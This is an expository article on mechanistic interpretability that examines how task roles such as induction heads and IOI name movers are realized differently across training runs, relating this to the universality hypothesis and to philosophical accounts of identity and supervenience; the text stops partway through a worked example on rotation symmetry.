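# Multiple realizability of task roles across training runs and the universality hypothesis

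## Components, task roles and training runs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to try to work out how it produces its outputs. Researchers often describe a part of a network by what it does, for example by saying that a neuron detects curves or that an attention head copies names. Such a description ascribes a *task role*, which is what the part contributes to the network's performance of a stated task on a stated range of inputs. The evidence usually comes from one network, produced by one training run. A network trained again from different random starting weights may do the task just as well, but with a different part or arrangement of parts carrying the role. Philosophers call this *multiple realization*, and they call the part or organised set of parts that carries a role in a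 given network the role's *realizer*. How often multiple realization occurs bears on the *universality hypothesis*, the conjecture that networks trained in similar ways develop similar parts.

### Inside a transformer

Much of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely it is to come next. At each position, the network holds a vector that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers "read" from the stream and "write" to it, which in both cases means multiplying by a matrix of learned weights.

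Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a query from the stream at the current position and a key from the stream at each position up to that one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives that key's position. A separate pair of matrices determines what the head takes from the attended position and adds to the stream at the current one. Elhage and colleagues call the query-key mechanism the QK circuit and the mechanism formed by the other two matrices the OV circuit. Where a head reads is therefore separable from what it writes, and an account of the head's role has to cover both.

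Neurons belong to the other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and work on one position at a time. A neuron's activation is σ(w·x + b), where x is the rescaled residual stream, w the neuron's input weights, b a bias and σ a fixed non-linear function. The neuron then adds its output weights, multiplied by that activation, to the stream. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that one can study a neuron through the inputs that activate it or through its downstream effects.

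A *component* is any part of a network that a researcher can single out and intervene on: a neuron, an attention head, a subspace of activations, or a set of these. Components that together perform a task, along with the connections between them, make up a *circuit*. Researchers describe circuits at different levels of detail. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses features as nodes, where a feature is a direction in a layer's activation space that tracks some property of the input. Other researchers use whole attention heads as nodes. Two networks could share a circuit at the coarser level and differ at the finer one.

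Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce prediction error. The random seed determines the initial weights and, in many set-ups, the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed leaves the architecture, data source and settings the same. Gurnee and colleagues treat a change of seed as the smallest possible change, so the agreement they find between seeds is a rough upper bound on the agreement to expect when model size or training data also change.

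Some differences between two training runs have no effect on what the network computes. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) note in *Convergent Learning* that reordering a layer's units, along with their outgoing weights, produces an equivalent network. The residual stream has a similar symmetry, since rotating it together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves behaviour unchanged. Training also does not favour the sixth head of a layer over the second for a given role. An address such as "layer 9, head 6" therefore does not identify the corresponding component in another run, and anyone comparing runs must match components by some other criterion.

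### Two running examples

The first example is the *induction head*. Suppose the text contains A B, then other tokens, then A again, and the network has to predict the next token. At B, a previous-token head in an early layer attends one token back and writes into B's stream the information that A came before. At the second A, a head in a later layer forms a query from A. The query best matches the key at B, because that key comes from a stream that now carries information about the preceding A. The later head attends to B, and its OV circuit raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues found such pairs of heads in transformers with two attention layers; a one-layer model cannot compose heads in this way. The mechanism works on repeated strings of random tokens, so it does not depend on memorising which words tend to follow which.

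Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, later needed a definition they could apply to large models, where reading the mechanism off the weights is much harder. They count a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The definition does not refer to a previous-token head or to any particular weights.

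The second example is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads, does this. They describe a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position. Induction heads, which use the output of previous-token heads, also supply this information. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use it to alter the queries of the *name-mover heads*, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.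 Researchers still use the task to test methods, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### How researchers ascribe a role

Researchers usually start by observing a component's activity. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers put an average attention probability of 0.59 on the indirect object, and that the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). When they passed the encodings of names through each head's OV matrix, the same name was among the top five logits in over 95% of cases for the three name movers, against under 20% for an average head. These results are good evidence of what the heads do when they attend to a name, but they don't show whether the network relies on them. A component's activity can also be misleading. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture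 detector whose activity correlates closely with that of a dog-body detector.

*Ablation* tests whether a network relies on a component by removing the component's contribution. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on the average output, so the results are noisy. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but use three unrelated names. This removes information about which name matters while preserving the fact that a name is there. A large fall in performance then shows that the network was using something the component supplied, but doesn't identify what it was.

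Ablating the components that normally fill a role may reduce performance only slightly, because others can take over. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, other heads took over and the logit difference (the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John") dropped by only 5%. Of the eight "backup name movers" they then picked out, four had closely resembled name movers before the ablation, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the subject. Wang and colleagues guess that this backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Whatever the cause, the heads that realize name-moving can change while the weights stay the same.

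*Patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the network on one input and replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. Wang and colleagues introduced a variant, path patching, in which the replacement reaches only chosen downstream targets. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from effects that pass through other heads. Patching the direct path to the logits from the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, counting from zero), caused large drops in the logit difference. Patching the same path from heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, because these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Patching thus locates an effect along a route, relative to the two inputs compared. If the inputs differ in several respects, the researcher cannot tell from the result which of them mattered.

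An *interchange intervention* uses the same replacement to find out what information a component carries. The researcher picks a second input that differs in one hypothesised variable, predicts how the output should change if the component carries that variable, and checks the prediction. Wang and colleagues did something close to this to test whether the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the name "John" or the position where it first appeared. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences with an altered position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position reduced it by less than 8% as much. So on these sentences the heads carry position. The finding covers the fifteen templates that Wang and colleagues used and does not rule out that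 other components carry the same variable.

A component's role depends closely on the task. On repeated random tokens, an induction head predicts the next token. In the IOI circuit, heads that pass the same tests for prefix matching and copying supply a pointer to an earlier position, though Wang and colleagues did not establish how. The term "induction head" describes what such a head does on one range of inputs, and the same head can have a different role on others.

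Wang and colleagues also test the circuit as a whole, using three criteria. *Faithfulness* requires a small gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the proposed circuit. The circuit alone keeps 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. *Completeness* requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to stay small when any set K of the circuit's components is removed from both. The gap was small when K was chosen at random or was a whole class of heads, but a search for sets that widen it found gaps as large as 3.09. *Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to make some difference, and each did. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so even within a single network, faithfulness does not identify a unique set of components.

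The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, using more than 50,000 head ablations, to test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning (better prediction of later tokens from earlier ones). They rate their evidence as strong and causal only for small attention-only models; for the largest models, it is correlational.

### The universality hypothesis

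The universality hypothesis began as a question about image classifiers. Li and colleagues observed that networks trained from different initial weights tend to perform similarly, and asked whether they also learn similar features or reach the same accuracy by unrelated means. They called it "convergent learning" when networks learn features that match one to one, or groups of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces. To test for it, they trained four networks that differed only in initialization, recorded every unit's activity on the same images, and paired units across networks by correlation. They found that some features recurred across networks while others appeared in only one.

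*Zoom In* turned the question into a claim about mechanisms. The essay opened a series of articles that reverse-engineered InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the third of its three "speculative claims" reads: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several architectures, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They thought a proper demonstration would characterise several features, then show that those same features, and not just correlated ones, form in many models and are connected by the same weights. If the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features once and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing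 every year.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. *Strong universality* is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. *Weak universality* is the claim that models share underlying principles, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments on small networks favoured the weak form, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) interprets the evidence the same way. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports no definitive conclusion about features and mixed results about circuits.

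The question is still open in 2026. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that features recur across seeds up to a rotation of the activation space. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares circuits for numerical comparison across families of transformers. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* looks for features shared by pairs of vision models.

The weak form is harder to refute than the strong one, because almost any two solutions to the same task share a principle if they are described abstractly enough. The difficulty with the strong form is deciding what counts as the "same".

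### Four levels of agreement

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses in which two networks can be the same. They agree *functionally* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, for example if both continue the sentence with "Mary". They agree *algorithmically* if they reach those outputs by the same computational steps, such as finding the repeated name and excluding it. They agree *representationally* if their activations encode the same information, such as where "John" first appeared. They agree in *implementation* if individual components do the same specialised job, for example if each network has a name-mover head. Each kind of agreement is usually a matter of degree.

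Agreement between networks at one of these levels does not guarantee agreement at the levels before it, as induction heads show. Elhage and colleagues point out that where position information is available in the residual stream, a network can build an induction head by a second algorithm, which does arithmetic on positions and does not need keys shifted by a previous-token head. Two networks might then each have a head that passes both of Olsson and colleagues' tests, and so agree in that component, but differ in the steps that lead up to it. Evidence for universality at one level therefore supports it only at that level until someone tests the others.

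Suppose someone retrains GPT-2 small from a new seed. The new network completes the sentences with "Mary" as reliably as before, and interventions show that something in it still carries the right name to the output. But no single head meets the criteria for a name mover; instead, several heads and some MLP neurons move the name together. "Head 9.9 moves the name" is still true of the old network, but since the new network has the role without the same component, it is unclear what the claim was about. It might be about that one head, about a kind of head that any network with the role must contain, or about a pattern of causal dependence that weights other than the old network's could also produce.

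## Identity and supervenience as accounts of what a role depends on

Suppose a researcher reports that layer 5, head 5 of a trained transformer is an induction head. The "is" could mean that the role is identical to a kind of component (type identity), or that whatever fills the role in this network is identical to one particular head (token identity). Or it could mean only that facts about the network determine which role the head has (supervenience). Philosophers developed these readings for the relation between mind and brain. The readings differ in what a second training run could disprove.

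### Three identity claims

Identity is a stronger relation than correlation. J. J. C. Smart, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007), defines the identity theory of mind as the view that experiences just are brain processes and do not merely accompany them. The matching claim about networks is that having the induction role just is being a certain component. Whether that claim is true depends on how one specifies the component.

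The crudest account identifies a role with a location, so that having the induction role means being head 5 in layer 5. Training with a new seed refutes this account if the role appears in a different head, and so does merely reordering the heads in a layer. A location is still a convenient name for a part of one network, but there is no reason to expect the same location to have the same role in another.

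*Type identity* identifies a role with a kind of component instead of an address. It claims that having role R and being of kind K are the same property, so in every possible network a component has R if and only if it is a K. The stock example from philosophy, which McGinn uses in *Mental and Physical Events*, is that the property of pain is the property of C-fibre firing. Type identity implies a one–one relation. Hill (2019) explains in *Mind, identity theory of* that if creatures with very different brains can have the same experiences, the relation is one–many and the theory is false.

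For the induction role, K might be "a head whose QK circuit matches the current token against keys that carry the preceding token, and whose OV circuit copies the token it attends to". The claim would be false if any head had the role without being a K or was a K without having the role.

K must be defined independently of the role. If K means "head that passes Olsson and colleagues' two tests", type identity is true by definition and no retrained network could count against it. The claim has content only if K describes weights or wiring, as the K proposed above does. With that K, the claim is false if some network builds its induction head by arithmetic on positions, the alternative that Elhage and colleagues describe. A defender could then restrict the claim to networks that lack position information in the residual stream, or let K be "either mechanism". According to the Internet Encyclopedia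 of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, defenders of the identity theory of mind have responded in both ways, by restricting the claim to a species or structure or by allowing disjunctive physical kinds.

*Token identity* is the claim that the particular thing carrying the role in this network is this particular component. It implies nothing about other networks. As McGinn points out, particulars can be identical even though the properties we use to describe them are not. For example, Superman is Clark Kent, but being a flying man is not the same property as being a journalist. Likewise, the induction head can be layer 5, head 5 in one network and layer 7, head 2 in another, even if the two heads share no interesting property apart from the role. The evidence for a token identity comes from interventions on a single network, and a second training run cannot refute it.

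Token identity is very easy to satisfy if any set of components can count as the bearer of a role, since some set will always qualify. In the IOI circuit, for example, the sets with and without the backup heads are about equally faithful. Anyone who claims that one of these sets carries the role in GPT-2 small has to explain why it is that set and not the other.

### Supervenience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) defines a set of properties A as *supervening* on a set B if two things cannot differ in their A-properties without differing in their B-properties. Applied to networks, this means that two components cannot differ in task role without some difference in the underlying facts, which make up the *supervenience base*.

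The word "cannot" allows for different strengths. *Weak* supervenience compares things only within one possible world, for instance the heads of all the networks that actually exist. *Strong* supervenience also compares things across possible worlds, so it covers heads in networks that nobody has trained. A researcher who wants to infer anything about the next training run needs the strong version. In symbols it reads:

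□∀x∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

Let A be the set of task roles, B the set of base properties, and □ mean "necessarily". The formula means that, necessarily, if a component x has a role F in A, then x has some property G in B such that, necessarily, every component y with G also has F. Removing the second □ gives weak supervenience. For an induction head, G could be very long, such as a full list of weights and connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the formula is slightly stronger than the definition in words, unless B also contains every property that can be built from its members with "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers such as "some". This is a mild requirement for networks, because a list of weights already joins many properties with "and".

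The same idea can be written as a function f from base states to roles. The function assigns each base state exactly one role but can assign the same role to many base states, which allows multiple realization. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses functions of this sort to connect the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description for information-processing systems: what a system computes, by which algorithm, and in what physical implementation. One function maps implementations to algorithms, and a second maps algorithms to computations. The second function maps both bubble sort and merge sort, for example, to "sort a list".

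Chandaria and colleagues add that it is unsurprising that such functions are many-to-one, since describing a system more coarsely just means putting different detailed states into one class. So two networks with the same role but different weights are, by themselves, weak evidence of anything, because almost any two networks with the same role will differ in some weight.

People who assert supervenience usually mean that it holds in only one direction. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, suggests reading such claims with an unspoken "and not vice versa" at the end. But supervenience can hold in both directions, as it does between the area of a circle and its radius.

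Type identity entails supervenience. If R is identical to K, and K is among the base properties, then two components with the same base properties are alike with respect to K, and therefore R. Supervenience does not entail type identity. Let b₁ be a network in which an induction head relies on a previous-token head, and b₂ a network in which one relies on arithmetic on positions. Then f(b₁) and f(b₂) are both "induction head", and any exact copy of either network has the role too, so supervenience is satisfied. But the two networks share no single kind that could be identical to the role, unless "b₁ or b₂" counts as a kind. (Jaegwon Kim argued that strong supervenience always supplies such a disjunction; whether it deserves to be called a kind is disputed.) Token identity entails neither type identity nor supervenience, because it picks out the bearer of the role without specifying what makes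 it the bearer.

Someone who accepts supervenience can therefore also accept type identity. Supporters and opponents of type identity disagree about whether the states that f maps to one role have anything else in common. Evidence that different runs realize a role differently can count against type identity but not against supervenience. Refuting supervenience requires two cases with the same base state and different roles.

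Such a refutation is useful because it also rules out type identities. If a role does not supervene on a certain base, it is not identical to any kind defined in terms of that base, including kinds nobody has proposed yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this strategy an argument by appeal to a false implied supervenience thesis.

### The component alone

To find out what a property depends on, one can hold the thing itself fixed, vary its surroundings and check whether the property changes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* uses this method to examine whether an object could differ aesthetically from an intrinsic duplicate with a different origin or historical context. The method works just as well for finding out what an attention head's role depends on.

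The smallest plausible base for a head's role is the head's own weights. Take the four weight matrices of an induction head that works by shifted keys and copy them into a later layer of a second network of the same size. Suppose the earlier layers of this second network add nothing to the residual stream. The key at B then carries no information that A came before it. When A occurs again, the copied head forms its query as before, but no key matches it, and the head fails the prefix-matching test. Even if the second network does contain a previous-token head, that head may write the information in directions of the residual stream that the copied head does not read. This thought experiment does not show how often a transplanted head would keep its role in practice, but one possible case is enough to show that the role does not supervene on the head's weights. By the argument above, the role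 is also not identical to any kind of head defined by its own weights.

Bennett illustrates the difference between local and global supervenience with a dollar bill. The shapes printed on the bill supervene *locally* because they depend only on how the ink is arranged on that piece of paper. Being a US dollar supervenes *globally*, on a wider set of facts that includes who printed the bill and where, so a perfect counterfeit with the same ink in the same places is not a dollar. The induction role also depends on things outside the component that has it.

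The copied head has almost exactly the structure of an example by the philosophers Paull and Sider, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reproduces. They define a property M that an object has if it has P and some other object has Q. Let P be "has these weights" and Q be "is a previous-token head that writes where those weights read". In one world, object a has P and object b has Q, so a has M. In another world, c has P and is alone, so c lacks M. Since a and c are alike in P and Q but differ in M, M does not strongly supervene on P and Q when we compare objects one at a time. It does supervene globally, because the distribution of P and Q over a whole world fixes which objects have M.

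Supervenience fails here because M is a relational property and the base contains only intrinsic ones. If we add "shares a network with a suitable previous-token head" to the base, a and c are no longer alike, so they are no longer a counterexample. We can therefore include the same facts by describing either the head's relational properties or the whole network.

### The whole network

The base state on which a head's role supervenes has to be a pair, consisting of a network and the head's place in it. The network alone is not enough, because two heads in the same network can have different roles.

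Global supervenience also comes in several strengths. They differ in what they require when two networks, each treated as a small world, have components that can be matched one to one so that all weights and connections agree. *Weak global* supervenience requires only that some one-to-one matching, possibly a different one, preserves roles. That would allow two identical networks to have one induction head each, in layer 5 of the first and layer 7 of the second. *Intermediate global* supervenience rules this out by requiring at least one matching to preserve weights, connections and roles together. But it would still allow two heads in one network to have different roles despite having exactly the same weights and connections. *Strong global* supervenience excludes that case too, because it requires every matching that preserves weights and connections to preserve roles as well. No interpretability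 researcher would accept either case, so they need the strong version.

The strong claim holds, at least once a task and a set of inputs are given, because the weights and the input determine every activation, with or without an intervention, and so determine the result of any test that a researcher might use to ascribe a role. The base does not need to include the training history. If two runs with different seeds ended in the same weights, their heads would have the same roles. The comparison with the dollar bill fails here, because a bill's origin does matter to what it is.

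If a head did the same job on every task, the network and the head's place in it would be enough to determine its role, and the proviso about the task and the inputs would be unnecessary. Two studies from 2026 tested whether heads keep the same job across tasks.

### One network, several tasks

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the information in the prompt fixed and changed only the instruction. Each prompt states whether a small graph has an edge from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. One instruction asks whether both steps of the path A→B→C are present, and the other asks whether the edge A→C is present. In each of five open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they selected three attention heads at increasing depth and one later point in the residual stream. They shifted each head's output by plus and minus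 two standard deviations along a direction that separates the two instructions, and measured how the later sites responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the smallest model, changing the instruction more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 standard deviations per unit of shift. Its influence on the second head went from −0.0145 to 0.001.

The size of the change in the pattern differs a good deal between models. Mohapatra and Bassett treat each task's influences as a vector and measure the angle between the two vectors. For the three heads alone, the angle is 31° in Qwen3-14B but only 0.5° in Gemma-2-9B. They also report that influence rotates more than importance. A site's importance is how much the correct answer's margin falls when the site's activation is replaced by its average. That comparison depends on the residual-stream site, which accounts for at least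 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vectors. Without that site, the difference between the two angles is not distinguishable from zero in any of the four models compared.

Their second experiment shows a much larger change. Gemma and Qwen were instructed to report whether one fact in a numbered list, either fact 1 or fact 2, was present. Mohapatra and Bassett left the written instruction at "fact 1" and added the average difference between activations under the two instructions to the residual stream before layer 12. Across edits in both directions, each model switched to the other instruction's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random edits of the same size changed none of the answers. The edits also switched which fact the heads responded to. In Gemma, the deepest of the three heads had a mean squared response of 16.4 to a change in fact 1 and 0.2 to a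 change in fact 2 before the edit, and 0.1 and 16.7 after it.

When Mohapatra and Bassett restored one of the two deeper heads to its unedited output, they undid only 0.6% to 1.6% of the shift in the answer. Most heads in the later layers had changed their responses in the same way, so this head is one of many that follow a change made upstream. These results don't establish that the answer changed because the head's role changed from reporting one fact to reporting another. It is also unclear whether its role changed at all, since one could also describe the head as having a single role throughout, responding to whichever fact the network has been asked about.

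Such a redescription is always possible because a head's weights stay the same across prompts and compute one fixed function of the head's input. The network and the head's place in it determine what the head contributes to every task on every range of inputs. But when researchers call a head a name mover or an induction head, they are describing its contribution to one task on one range of inputs, and they need to know the task and the inputs to identify that contribution.

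The redescription is less natural when a component helps with one task and hinders another. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for such cases among candidate *function-vector heads*, which are heads whose averaged outputs can make a model perform a task when added to a prompt that contains no examples of it. Wang gave three Pythia models (410 million to 1.4 billion parameters) prompts containing four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule such as "A if the sum is above 7", and a fifth pair to label. The rules came from two families, one using comparisons and the other divisibility.

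To classify the heads, Wang kept the fifth pair the same, changed the rule behind the examples, and measured how much of the resulting change in the answer came from each head's direct effect on the output. Heads that accounted for at least 5% of the change towards the correct label are "writers", and heads that pushed at least 5% the other way are "cancellers". On 500 new prompts per setting, zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Each group kept its direction of effect when Wang tested it on the other rule family.

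When Wang tested the groups found in the 410-million-parameter model on vocabulary tasks, the cancellers' effect depended on the task. Zeroing the cancellers from the comparison rules lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56, so these heads support the right answer on antonyms. Zeroing the same group raised the correct logit when the task was to name a country's capital, so the heads still reduce support for the right answer there. One member, layer 11, head 4, was the strongest canceller by direct contribution in both rule families. Zeroing it lowered the correct antonym's logit by 0.069 (95% interval 0.028 to 0.109) and made almost no difference for capitals.

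The size and meaning of this reversal are uncertain. The models label only 55% to 61% of the rule prompts correctly, where guessing would give about 50%, so "helping" and "hindering" refer to a task that they barely perform. The measure also changes with the task, as Wang acknowledges. For the rules, it compares the correct label with the wrong one, but for the vocabulary tasks it uses only the correct answer's logit. A head that raised every word's logit equally would therefore appear to support the right antonym without making the model more likely to choose it. The contrast between antonyms and capitals is more reliable because both tasks use the same measure, and the group's effect still has opposite signs on them.

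Neither study examined induction heads as such, but the induction heads in the IOI circuit are a comparable case. In that circuit, they supply a pointer instead of a prediction.

### The task and the inputs

The supervenience base has to include the standard of correctness separately from the inputs. Listing the inputs covers the instruction, which is part of the prompt, but it doesn't specify which answer is correct. If the IOI sentences stay the same but the model is scored on giving the name "John" instead of "Mary", the weights and activations don't change. However, a name-mover head that raises the logit of "Mary" now contributes to failure instead of success.

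The inputs matter even when the task stays the same. On text in which no token recurs, an induction head has no earlier occurrence to find, so ablating it there gives no evidence about copying. Mohapatra and Bassett measured an effect of the input in versions of Gemma and Qwen that they fine-tuned on graph tasks. The question was always whether two particular edges were both present. They applied the same perturbation to one head in two contexts that differed only in whether the second edge was present. When it was present, and the first edge could therefore decide the answer, a later head's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when it was absent.

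By these tests, the base for a component's role consists of the network's weights and wiring, the component's place in the network, the task and its standard for a correct answer, and the distribution of inputs. If any of these is left out, two cases can match in all the others and still differ in role. During an experiment, the base must also include any active intervention, because the edit before layer 12 changed what heads responded to while the weights and text stayed the same.

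This base is larger than necessary. Adding facts to a base never destroys supervenience, and most of a network's weights probably have no bearing on whether a given head is an induction head. Chandaria and colleagues, writing about consciousness, look for the coarsest description of a system that keeps every distinction relevant to the property in question. For the induction role, such a description would drop the exact weights and keep something like "an earlier component supplies each position with the token before it, and this head matches on that and copies". Type identity remains possible at that level, but the kind would have to be relational. A head would belong to it because of what the rest of its network does on a given task and range of text.

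## When two networks really differ in how they realize a role

A second training run counts against a type identity only if it yields the same role with a different kind of realizer. Both conditions are hard to establish, because two networks with equal scores on a task may behave differently, and two sets of weights that look unrelated may be the same mechanism in different coordinates. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science requires the realizers to be "relevantly different", and much of the recent philosophical debate is about what makes a difference relevant.

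### Corkscrews, watches and ferrets

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, two philosophers who doubt that multiple realization is common, have proposed a test. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) they start from what the concept is for: multiple realization has to be at least a prima facie obstacle to the identity theory. A difference that wouldn't trouble an identity theorist is therefore the wrong sort of difference. *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* gives their four conditions for things of types A and B to be multiple realizations of a kind:

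1. One way of classifying things puts As and Bs in the same kind.
2. A second way of classifying things puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate As from Bs in the second classification are among the features that put them together in the first.
4. The difference between As and Bs is distinct from the variation that already exists within the shared kind.

The third and fourth conditions matter most. Polger and Shapiro's main example, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Multiple Realization Book* recounts, is the corkscrew, a device for removing corks by twisting a screw. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ in kind if we classify by metal, but the metal doesn't affect how they remove corks, so the pair fails the third condition. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew pass because they use different mechanical principles to pull a cork. Two waiter's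 corkscrews with levers of different lengths also differ in something that helps to pull the cork, but this is ordinary variation among waiter's corkscrews, so the pair fails the fourth condition. *On Multiple Realization* (2017) applies the same reasoning to watches: a digital and an analogue watch are different realizations of the kind "watch", but two analogue watches with minute hands of different lengths are not.

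We can group networks' realizers by task role, for example with Olsson and colleagues' two tests for an induction head, but we have to distinguish them by mechanism. Two induction heads that differ only in their position within a layer are like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. A difference in how sharply they attend is like a difference in lever length. But an induction head that matches shifted keys and one that does arithmetic on positions differ in how they find the token to copy, which is a large part of what makes them induction heads. They are a good candidate for multiple realization, as are the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms that small networks learn for modular addition. Someone who describes mechanisms more coarsely could still put each pair in one kind.

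A well-known case from neuroscience shows two ways a claim of multiple realization can fail. Researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics reply that the rewired ferrets see much worse than normal ones, which makes it doubtful that they have the same capacity. Sceptics add that the rewired auditory cortex developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, which makes it doubtful that the realizer is of a different kind. Polger and Shapiro regard the remaining differences as variation within a kind, according to Godman in *Polger and Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*. Similarly, if name-moving turns up in layer 8 of a retrained network instead of layer 9, in a head that works in the same way, the role has moved, as vision did in the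 ferrets, but the mechanism is the same.

### Equal accuracy with different behaviour

Equally accurate networks can disagree on individual inputs, although researchers often treat them as doing the same thing. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested how much such networks can differ, using pairs of small convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the twenty pairs met this standard. On average, the two networks in a matched pair gave different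 answers for 3.06% of the images.

This is a lot of disagreement for networks that make so few errors. After 10,000 steps of the common training, the average accuracies across all twenty pairs were 98.60% and 98.48%, so the two error rates add up to 2.91%. Two networks can disagree only on an image that at least one of them gets wrong. If Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, the networks could have disagreed on at most 2.91% of them, and they disagreed on 2.74%. The two networks in a pair were about equally accurate but made almost entirely different mistakes.

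Whether such a pair has the same role depends on how one states the role. Both networks classify nearly all digits correctly, but they don't compute the same function from images to answers. Researchers comparing mechanisms should therefore state the role first, then check that the networks agree on each input across the range the role covers. Mutlu's figure can't be used to estimate how much language models differ between seeds, because the networks are tiny, the work is by a single author, and the networks in each pair differ in task order rather than initial weights. Even one such pair shows, though, that equal accuracy does not guarantee equal behaviour.

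*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, reports a stricter comparison. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters to track nested brackets, then trained four more from new seeds while keeping the first network's input and output weights fixed. McCann measured agreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between output distributions, which is zero only if two networks give every answer the same probability. Three of the four retrained networks fell below McCann's preset limit of 0.0001, and the other was at 0.00019. This close agreement makes the networks much better suited to a comparison of mechanisms.

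Researchers comparing single components across networks also need to apply the same tests to each, with the same thresholds. Otherwise, two heads that are both called name movers may not play the same role.

### Differences of notation

Once two networks are known to realize the same role, the next step is to discount differences that come from symmetries, such as reordered heads or a rotated residual stream. Reordering is the simpler case. Suppose a layer has two heads, the residual stream has two coordinates, and both heads attend fully to a position where the stream is x = (3, 1). Head 1 reads the first coordinate and writes twice its value into the second, so it contributes (0, 6). Head 2 reads the second coordinate and writes five times its value into the first, so it contributes (5, 0). Together, they add (5, 6) to the stream.

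In a second network, the two heads' weights are swapped. Head 1 now contributes (5, 0) and head 2 contributes (0, 6), so the sum is still (5, 6). The sums also match for every other input, because the order of addition doesn't matter. But someone comparing the networks by head number would conclude that head 1 has changed its role, since ablating it removes 6 from the second coordinate in the first network and 5 from the first coordinate in the second network. The twelve heads in a layer of GPT-2 small can be arranged in 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent orders.

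Swapping heads between layers is not a symmetry, because a head can read only what earlier layers have written. If a role moves from layer 9 to layer 8 after retraining, the wiring really has changed. The change may still be irrelevant to how the network performs the role, just as the metal a corkscrew is made of is irrelevant to how it pulls a cork.

Rotation is harder to notice. Suppose an early layer writes two features into a two-dimensional activation space: "is a name" along the direction (1, 0) and "has occurred before" along (0, 1). A token that has these features with strengths 2 and 1 has the activation h = (2, 1). A later component with reading weights w = (3, 1) gets

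w·h = 3×2 + 1×1 = 7.

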